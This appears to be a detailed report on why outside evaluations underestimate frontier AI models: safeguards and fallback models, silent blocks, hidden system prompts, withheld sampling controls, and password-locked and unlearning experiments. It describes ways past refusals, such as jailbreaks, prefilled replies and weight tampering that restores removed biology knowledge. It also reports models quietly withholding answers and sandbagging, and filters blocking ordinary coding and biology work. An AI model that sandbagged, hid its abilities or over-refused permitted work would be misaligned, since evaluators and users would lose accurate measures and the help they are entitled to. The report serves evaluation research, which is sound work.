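The fourth is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each model attempted five times. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3, a gap of 3.7 points. A safeguard interrupted 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts, but Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7 per cent on its own, finished them and made up most of the loss. If Anthropic had counted the interrupted attempts as failures, Fable 5 would have scored between 63.4 and 79.1 per cent, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 completed successfully. The safeguards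 would then appear to lower the score by at least 8.9 points. Terminal-Bench is a general coding test, so this also shows that classifiers can interrupt a good deal of work with no obvious connection to weapons or hacking.

Anthropic publishes no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because, it says, the classifiers fired throughout the tests and made the model's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. If Anthropic is right, Opus 4.8's results roughly match what a tester would get from Fable 5 with fallback switched on.

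| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: make a program crash without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench: share of exploit stages reached | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: build a complete exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The error grows with task difficulty. A tester would underestimate the model by about 6 points at triggering a known flaw, and by a factor of ten at building a full exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Full exploits are closer to what OpenAI's Critical threshold covers, so the underestimate is largest on the tasks that matter most for a release decision.

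Opus 4.8 is an imperfect stand-in. In the ExploitBench runs, Fable 5 worked for 27 turns on average before the switch, so Opus 4.8 would inherit a better start than it could make alone. However, Anthropic directs security researchers to Opus 4.8 with access through its verification programme, which suggests that Opus 4.8 also blocks some of this work by default. A member of the public might therefore get less than the right-hand column shows.

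Independent tests by the UK institute support the higher figures. Early versions of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. The institute judged Mythos 5 better at attacking small, poorly defended networks than any publicly available model it had tested.

Anthropic's choice is defensible, since the score without safeguards is the relevant one for the worst case and reflects what Mythos 5's approved users can access. But it means Anthropic publishes paired scores mainly for tests where the safeguards seldom interfere. Where they interfere constantly, readers have one measured score and must rely on Anthropic's account of the other. Another example is ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program from its compiled form. Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 per cent, and Anthropic left Fable 5 out because its classifiers block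 that kind of work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes another pair of models with identical weights, and Anthropic notes in each section which one it tested. The filters changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer model allows anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, and its filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. An outsider who ran the same security test on both public models could see the score jump only because the filters were looser.

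### Refusals that remain after the filters go

Comparing a model's scores with filters on and off measures only part of the total underestimate. The rest is the gap between the unfiltered score and the best the model could do. That gap comes partly from short time limits and poor elicitation, and partly from trained refusals, which remain when a developer switches off the filters.

Wang and colleagues point out that this was true of the trusted access programmes they used. Their count of open refusals would miss the kind of quiet withholding that SecureBio's experts found in GPT-5.5.

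A model described as having no safeguards can still refuse requests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 this way when it explains which form it tests, but it also reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The company keeps a separate helpful-only version for some tests. A reader who took Mythos 5.1's scores as those of a model that never refuses would make the mistake that Bowen and colleagues found in Meta's "without guardrails" results.

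Testers without an unfiltered version could try to get round the safeguards instead. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum effort, lost only 7.7 per cent.

Removing a model's trained refusals changes its weights, so the test no longer compares the same model with and without safeguards. In Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5, for example, the expert red-teaming, the trials with people and the automated tests on known biological weapons all used a helpful-only version from earlier in training. Anthropic didn't compare that version directly with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. If the two had scored differently, nobody could have said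 how much of the difference came from refusals and how much from the later training.

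## What independent benchmarks recorded when public models blocked their questions

Companies that rank AI models normally test the version customers buy. When Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers refused some of the testers' questions and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8. Testers scored the blocked questions in different ways, and their published results for the same product differ widely.

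*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 automatically answered any request that a classifier flagged. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it. The API returned a refusal for flagged requests unless the tester had turned on fallback. Two testers running the same questions could therefore get a full set of answers or one with large gaps.

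Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before the launch with Anthropic's cooperation and with fallback on. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a blended score of 64.9, which put Fable 5 first, and reported fallback on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. Fallback affected 9 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2 per cent of GDPval-AA, which imitates office work.

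Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial, coding and academic tasks, got so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity that it also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those Opus 4.8 took over by searching the logs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation would not let its private questions be kept.

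| Tester | What it did with blocked questions | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Let Opus 4.8 answer them | 64.9 on its index |
| Vals AI, first score | Let Opus 4.8 answer them | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, 75.1% on its overall index |
| Vals AI, second score | Counted them as failures | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, 74.9% on its overall index |
| Agents' Last Exam | Reported the groups separately | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks, 22.0% overall |
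| ARC Prize | Did not test | None |

Vals AI's two GPQA scores for Fable 5 differ by 37.6 points. If they come from the same run, that difference is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a block. The filters must then have blocked at least 37.6 per cent of the questions, and at most 44.4 per cent, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6 per cent correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89 and 100 per cent. The lower score, which dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th, reflects blocks on about two in five questions and very few wrong answers.

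The safeguards barely changed Fable 5's overall index score because they blocked questions in only a few subjects. That small change is representative for most customers but greatly understates the effect on biologists.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam don't quite fit together. The team reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 finished itself and 17.6 per cent on tasks Opus 4.8 took over. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35 per cent of tasks, the overall pass rate would be about 21 per cent. The published rate of 22.0 per cent implies that it took over about 15 per cent. The 35 per cent may count something else, such as tasks with any flag. The 17.6 per cent also reflects the work of both models, because Opus 4.8 continued work that Fable 5 had begun.

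ARC Prize's decision removed a different kind of evidence, which comes from private questions. These are valuable because a model can't have seen the answers in training, and testers of dangerous capabilities often keep their questions private for safety as well. A data-retention rule can stop these testers from evaluating even a model that would answer every question.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That conclusion is fair for biology and cybersecurity, but too strong for subjects where the filters rarely fired.

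### Several configurations under one name

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that testers could not see. According to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make the model less effective at developing advanced language models instead of falling back on such requests. It could do this by, for example, altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

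Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, and its revised card describes a fallback to an Opus model instead. The hidden version probably had a tiny effect on general benchmarks. But anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research in those two days could have recorded a low score with no refusal, empty reply or change of model name to explain it.

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and then released it again with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. The score for debugging software from the records it produces while running fell from 69.67 to 50.33 per cent, while the score for connecting software systems fell only from 61.33 to 59.33 per cent. In a separate test of office-style work, the second release solved 243 of 480 tasks, against 246 for the first. Mercor attributes the loss to the safeguards,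 but also suggests that the new release struggles with diagnosis. A filter that misclassified log analysis as hacking would lower the score even if the model were no worse at diagnosis.

In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while work on the filter continued. The company then rewrote its rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

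A drop that large would raise some benchmark scores sharply. If the retuned filter blocked 85 per cent fewer GPQA questions, and Fable 5 did as well on the newly unblocked questions as on the rest, its score with refusals counted as failures would rise from 56 per cent to between 84 and 93. That would look like a large gain in scientific ability between June and August, though only the filter had changed. The effect could be smaller, since Anthropic measured the 85 per cent reduction on requests in its own products, and GPQA also covers chemistry and physics.

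Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August in Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, testers could therefore get different results depending on which company sold them access. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, while blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, so a blended biology score could rise simply because a better model was answering the blocked questions.

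This does little to help outsiders measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The retuning mainly unblocked everyday health and classroom questions, which tests of dangerous capabilities don't need.

Filters can also react to material the tester didn't write. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its benchmarks, Fable 5.1's refusals usually came after the analysis had begun. By then the model had typically run four commands, and in 40 per cent of these cases it had opened a data file in a format biologists use for single-cell measurements. A tester who checked only the wording of the prompts would not have expected these refusals.

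### Empty replies and refusals in words

Fable 5 labels its blocks, but some other models return only an empty reply, so the tester has to guess why. *FUSE*, which found up to 78.6 per cent of replies empty, used twelve commercial models to measure how much this guess matters.

The 78.6 per cent figure comes from one of three tests, in which an automated attacker sought dangerous chemical or biological help from each model over five rounds of conversation. Three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68 to 79 per cent of turns. GPT-5.4 did so in 15 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 28 per cent, and the other seven models in less than 3 per cent. In a separate test of 200 single requests, Opus 4.8 returned nothing 17 per cent of the time and gave a written refusal just 1 per cent of the time.

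*FUSE* had a second AI model rate how usable each harmful answer was, from 0 to 100, and multiplied the average rating by the share of requests the tested model answered. It calculated this score in two ways. The first counts an empty reply as safe, which matches what a user receives. The second counts it as an answer of the tested model's usual severity, which estimates what a user would receive without the filter.

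| Model | Refused in words | Empty | Severity when it answered | Expected harm, empty counted as safe | Expected harm, empty counted as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 0% | 75.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

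Opus 4.8 looks less dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, when blocked questions are counted as safe, but it has the highest expected harm of all twelve models when they are counted as answered. The paper warns that a developer can improve an endpoint's score by tightening a filter without making the model less capable, and that the operator can switch off or reconfigure the filter.

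The ratings are rough. The AI judge scored harmful answers about 18 points higher than human experts did, and the paper uses the judge only to rank models. All twelve models' severity scores are within nine points of each other, so the rankings depend heavily on how often each model answered.

*FUSE* also reported scores for just the conversations with no empty replies, to try to separate the models' own resistance from the filter's effect. Opus 4.8 still scored 98.5 out of 100 for defence. Opus 4 fell from 89.9 to 69.4, which suggests that the filter had made the model seem harder to persuade than it was. These conversations are a biased sample, though, because they are the ones least likely to trigger the filter.

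The blocks may have seemed "silent" partly because of the tester's software. *FUSE* inferred filtering because the empty replies carried no error message. If the Opus models' blocks carried a label, as Fable 5's do, a tester could have identified many of them by saving it.

The paper's own knowledge test has the same problem, because it marks an empty reply as a wrong answer. The test has 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Knowledge scores rose with each release in every model family, with one exception in biology, where Opus 4.8 scored 78.4 per cent and the older Opus 4.5 scored 84.7. Opus 4.8 may know less biology, or a filter may have blocked some of its answers.

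### A restricted model far ahead of the public ones

Blocks can further distort comparisons between a public model and a restricted one, because the two may face different safeguards. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model received the fix and had three attempts of up to 300 turns to build an exploit. They credited progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to making the browser run the attacker's code.

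Claude Mythos Preview, which the researchers used under an agreement with Anthropic, reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight public models, which they accessed through ordinary APIs, never reached that step in the main test.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8 | Ran attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | 37 | 35 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
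| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the top step once, on a single flaw, when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software.

The paper doesn't state which cybersecurity safeguards were active for any of the nine models. The public models clearly weren't blocked outright, because most got a long way up the ladder. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it made any progress in ExploitGym, so the filters in this paper's tests must have been off, weaker, or less sensitive to the prompts.

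Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by their reasoning. Many runs stalled with plenty of turns left, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. But a filter or a reluctant model would also end runs early. The researchers scanned the records for standard refusals and checked some by hand. The problems they describe are attempts to use hard-coded memory addresses or probe the grading system. A scan for standard refusals is unlikely to catch a model that holds back without openly refusing.

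Most of the gap probably still reflects a real difference in capability. Without filters, GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview in ExploitGym, but the target software's defences were off in that comparison. *ExploitBench* kept V8's defences on throughout. Its results are good evidence that Mythos Preview is far better at this work than the public models were when Lee and Brumley tested them. They are weaker evidence of how much of the difference would remain if every model had the same access.

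When Lee and Brumley ran a second version of the test that prompted models to keep going, Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 11 flaws instead of 23. The drop came from API failures rather than blocked questions, because its API failed about three times as often in the middle of runs and ended them early.

### Service failures that looked like refusals

Evaluators can also mistake service errors for refusals. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately insecure server. An early draft reported a refusal rate of 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem withdrew the figure after reading the full logs, because all 91 events counted as refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

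The software that ran the attacks labelled both model refusals and failed calls as "refused", and it did not retry failed calls. After an early "refusal" it sent a message reminding the model that the test was authorised, and after a later one it ended the run. The 91 failed calls made up 8 per cent of Claude's 1,135 calls, but they cut short 39 of its 100 runs because a single failure could end a run.

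Claude broke into all three services on the server in 61 runs, against 85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another 39 Claude runs were cut short, so Claude may have succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. The draft therefore made Claude look more cautious than it was, and even the corrected success rate makes it look less capable than it was. Discarding the interrupted runs would not give a clean comparison, because Erdem accidentally ran Claude at a higher randomness setting than the other three models.

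In the corrected results, no model kept refusing after it was reminded that the test was authorised. Erdem limits that finding to his prompt, which described the attack as an authorised security test. He did not test a prompt without that description.

Logging the response code and the reason for stopping could have prevented testers from confusing blocked requests with server overloads. An overloaded Anthropic server returns error code 529, while a blocked Fable 5 request returns the code for success with a reason for stopping. These fields make the two easy to tell apart, but that becomes very hard later if the testing software saves only the text.

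### What a careful report states

Testers first need to identify the model, date, access provider, software, fallback setting and substitute models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts "Default Fallback" in the name of the Fable 5.1 entry, where readers of the ranking will see it. The name should also include the benchmark version. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June but listed it at 62 in September, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the benchmark, the filters or both had changed.

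For each subject, the report should then count the questions that:

- the named model answered
- the model declined in words
- a filter blocked
- came back empty without a reason
- went to a substitute
- failed because of a service error
- the tester chose not to send

*FUSE* recommends publishing empty replies and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis reported fallback on 8 per cent of tasks for Fable 5 and on 4 per cent of output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) for Fable 5.1. Because the units differ, readers can't tell from these figures whether fallback became rarer.

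Evaluators need to report scores with and without the fallback model's help. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02 per cent over 267 runs, or 79.03 per cent if the 23 runs that used the fallback model count as failures. The difference is 16 runs, so 16 of those 23 succeeded. If Fable 5.1 had solved all 23 by itself, it would have scored 87.6 per cent. Readers can therefore place its unblocked score between 79.0 and 87.6 per cent.

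A table comparing several models should show what access the tester had to each, including any filters that a company had switched off. If the tester doesn't know, the table should say so. It should also explain why any model was left out, as ARC Prize did for Fable 5, because readers may otherwise assume that the model did badly or that nobody tried to test it.

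## Hidden instructions, fixed settings and limits on sampling

A tester can log every refusal, block and fallback and still report a score that is too low. The provider may have added instructions the tester can't read, or removed a setting that would have produced a better answer. The tester may also have run out of money or requests before the model's first success. These problems don't appear as blocked questions, so the worst-case bounds from earlier sections don't account for them.

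### Instructions the tester cannot read

On Anthropic's API, customers write their own system prompt and send it with each request. Claude Code uses one that Anthropic writes and revises as new models come out. A tester who runs Opus 4.7 through Claude Code is testing the model and Anthropic's instructions together.

Hidden instructions lowered at least one test score in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the prompt on 16 April to make the model less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss in quality. While looking into complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed. One test showed that the line had caused a 3 per cent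 drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it on 20 April.

Three per cent is small, but the instruction only concerned the length of replies. An instruction to avoid a subject could make the model fail every question on it. Anthropic found its figure while investigating the quality of coding work, so it's a poor guide to how a system prompt would affect scores on a test of hacking or biology.

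That spring, two other changes affected Claude Code but not the API. From 4 March to 7 April, Anthropic set the default reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) to medium instead of high. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company took over a week to find the cause of the bug. An outsider who tested Claude Code in those weeks could have recorded a low score with nothing in the logs to explain it.

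In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". In June it launched Fable 5 with the hidden limits on AI-research help described in the previous section, which could include changes to the user's prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and that Anthropic apologised the day after the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) now list "frontier_llm" as a refusal category. Testers can count these refusals, which they could not do when the limits were hidden.

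### Settings that customers can no longer change

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Customers of commercial APIs could once adjust the temperature of many models, and on some they could also read the probabilities or write the first words of the reply themselves. Customers can do much less of this with the newest models.

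On Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Anthropic returns an error if a customer changes the temperature or writes the start of the model's reply. OpenAI has also restricted customers' settings. In August 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, already listed temperature and log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models. For GPT-6 Astra, LiteLLM, a tool for routing requests to different models, reports that customers can't set the temperature while reasoning is on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from low to max and no way to switch reasoning off. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a vendor's overview, states that Astra returns no log-probabilities and that customers can't fine-tune it.

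| Control | What a tester could use it for | Models that withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Making repeated tries more varied, or testing several models at the same setting | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Log-probabilities | Reading the chance of a right answer from one request | GPT-6 Astra |
| First words of the reply | Getting an answer from a model that would otherwise open with a refusal | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5 |
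| Forced tool use | Keeping an agent at work when it would stop | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Switching reasoning off | Measuring how much a score depends on reasoning | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Full text of the reasoning | Telling a refusal or a weak effort from a real limit | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, which give a summary at most |

A tester who runs a model with published weights on their own machines keeps all of these controls.

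Temperature matters most on tasks that a model rarely solves. At a low temperature, repeated tries tend to produce the most common mistake again, while a higher one gives more variety and perhaps an occasional success. When the company fixes the temperature, testers can't change it, which also makes it harder to compare models. A tester using the newest models couldn't correct a mismatch like the one in Erdem's hacking experiment, where Claude ran at a higher temperature. Losing this control matters less for repeating a test exactly because, as Anthropic points out, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical replies.

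Log-probabilities greatly reduce the number of replies a tester has to sample. If a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 30 per cent, a tester with log-probabilities can read that figure from a single reply. Without them, the tester needs about 320 replies to estimate it to within five percentage points, or 160,000 for a test of 500 such questions. Charnock and colleagues list this more direct estimate of performance among the benefits of deeper access. They also give a reason to withhold log-probabilities, which is that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design. The reduction is smaller for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester still has to sample many chains of reasoning.

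Writing the start of a model's reply helps to separate refusal from ignorance. A tester could write "The correct option is" and let the model finish the sentence. A model that knows the answer will often give it, even if it would otherwise have refused. The same method helps attackers get past refusals, so developers have a good reason to remove it. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs instead, which fix the format of a reply but don't let the tester write its first words.

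Testers have lost a similar control over agents. Until recently, a tester could require a Claude model to call a tool on every turn, which would have kept it working on a task it would otherwise abandon. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 that request returns an error, so the tester can only ask the model to continue. This matters for models like Opus 4.7, which often gave up on ExploitGym's tasks within minutes. Testers also have less freedom to replay a failed run. If they reword an early message, Fable 5.2 rejects the request unless they remove the reasoning that followed, and the model then has to continue without it.

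Opus 4.6 returned a summary of its reasoning by default. From Opus 4.7 on, the reasoning field is empty unless the tester requests the summary, and no error message appears. A tester who changed only the model's name in an old script would lose evidence that could show whether the model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it held back. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply may not help, because Anthropic's refusal categories now include one called "reasoning_extraction".

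Some losses come from defaults that a careful tester can change. GPT-6.1 Sol runs at medium effort by default, three steps below its maximum. Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.8, reasons by default, and its reasoning counts towards the output length limit. A tester who moves an old test to Opus 5 without raising that limit may cut off some answers.

The argument that each of these controls leads testers to underestimate a model is based on how language models work, not on measured losses. Charnock and colleagues classify kinds of access but don't estimate how many points a tester loses without each one. Anthropic's guidance explains how to keep software running after the changes but doesn't cover their effect on test scores.

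### What a run of failures can rule out

Without log-probabilities, the tester has to estimate how often a model succeeds by running the same task many times. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still fail all of 20 tries about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 straight failures rule out only rates above 14 per cent by the usual 95 per cent standard. After *n* straight failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is at least 20.

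| Tries | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | Highest true rate that fits no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1% |

Blocked tries don't belong in the first column. If filters stopped 15 of 20 tries, the model made only five, and even if it failed all five, its true success rate could be as high as 45 per cent. The limit also applies only to the set-up the tester used. Three hundred failures under a hidden instruction to avoid the subject would be almost no evidence of how the same model performs without that instruction.

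Pooling different tasks can also hide a capability. If a model fails 100 tasks at one try each, its average success rate is probably below 3 per cent. But the result is also consistent with the model normally solving one of those tasks 19 times in 20 and happening to miss it this time. In a test for a dangerous capability, that task may be the one that matters.

The number of tries needed depends on which side has to prove its case. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model can't do the task, 20 failures do not overturn that presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model succeeds at least 5 per cent of the time, the developer needs 59 failures in a row to overturn it. The second presumption suits an inability argument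 better, because the developer is making the claim.

Cen and Alur also argue that auditors should at least be able to query a system, partly because they can then attribute what they observe to that system with certainty. On a safeguarded endpoint, they can attribute it with certainty to the product as a whole, but not to the model inside it.

Extra tries can greatly raise a model's success rate. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose from 71 to 100 per cent. Extra time helps some models more than others. In ExploitGym, for example, it helped Mythos Preview far more than Opus 4.6.

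A rare success matters more if the user can recognise it. Someone writing an exploit can run it to see whether it works, so one success in 50 tries may be all they need. Someone with 50 different protocols for growing a virus can't easily tell which one is right, and testing them all takes a laboratory and a long time. In the virus example, a tester who reports only the best of 50 answers would overstate the danger.

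Few outsiders can afford enough tries on long tasks. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task. An average Opus 4.6 run cost $21.76, so 100 attempts at all 898 tasks would cost almost $2 million. Rate limits also restrict sampling, and a tester who repeats a hazardous question 100 times risks a warning or a suspended account. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that it refuses in the biology category before the model produces any output, so testers pay for some tries that give them no information about the model.

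### What disclosure would fix

Companies could remove part of this uncertainty by disclosing more about a deployed model, without giving anyone a different one. Charnock and colleagues sort such disclosures into three levels. The lowest includes the system prompt and the tools the model can use, the middle includes sampling settings, and the highest includes the design of the agent software. They warn that attackers could exploit the more detailed information if it leaked.

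A tester who has an app's system prompt could run the same questions through the API with and without it and measure the difference. A dated record of changes to prompts, default settings and filters would show whether a score changed because of the model or because of one of these. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. If it published the results, outsiders could use them to correct their own scores.

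Anthropic already publishes some of this in machine-readable form. Since October its API has reported whether customers can switch off each model's reasoning, and it could also report when a prompt or filter last changed. Disclosure can't replace the missing controls, though, because a tester who learns that a company has fixed the temperature still can't find out how the model would perform at another one.

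## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

A tester who suspects that a score is too low usually can't check, because nobody knows what the model can do. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try different methods of recovering the ability without the password. Testing the model with the password gives them the true score, so they can work out how much of the ability each method recovers. If a model solves 20 per cent of problems without the password and 60 per cent with it, a method that raises the score to 50 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

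A locked model can stand in for one that sandbags, or for one whose training buried some knowledge without erasing it.

The methods for recovering a hidden ability need different kinds of access. Anyone who can query a model can reword a prompt or put worked examples in it. Fine-tuning access also allows *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on examples of correct answers, and *reinforcement learning*, which has the model make its own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To read or alter the model's internal activity while it runs, a tester needs the weights or an interface that exposes the same signals.

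### Password locks

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design using models with about 7 billion weights. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

On the first three tasks, which require long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden ability. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a model can learn more from a full solution than from a one-letter answer. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password, but examples from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

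The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model overtook the weaker model but often stayed far below its true level, however many examples it was given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw about Claude 3, because the company had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to fine-tune the model for its weapons and hacking tests.

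Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no example answers. It recovered most of the ability on the coding and error-explaining tasks. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure how much prompting alone could recover, since they had made no special effort to build locks that resisted it. Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), Hofstätter's team tried prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on the task, and found that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best.

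### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

Developers can also try to make a model forget dangerous material, a process called *unlearning*. An unlearned model answers a question about growing viruses incorrectly rather than refusing it, so an outsider can't tell whether the knowledge is gone.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made 65 versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model using eight unlearning methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or internal signals. The table gives the accuracy of the best version from each method on a four-option biology test, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

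| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
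| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks raised the unlearned models' scores by 1 to 14 points. Tampering raised them by 31 to 47 points for every method except TAR, which resisted tampering but left the model barely fluent. An outsider who tried every prompt attack on the model unlearned with representation rerouting would have recorded a score of 28 per cent, close to guessing, though the model could still reach 66 per cent.

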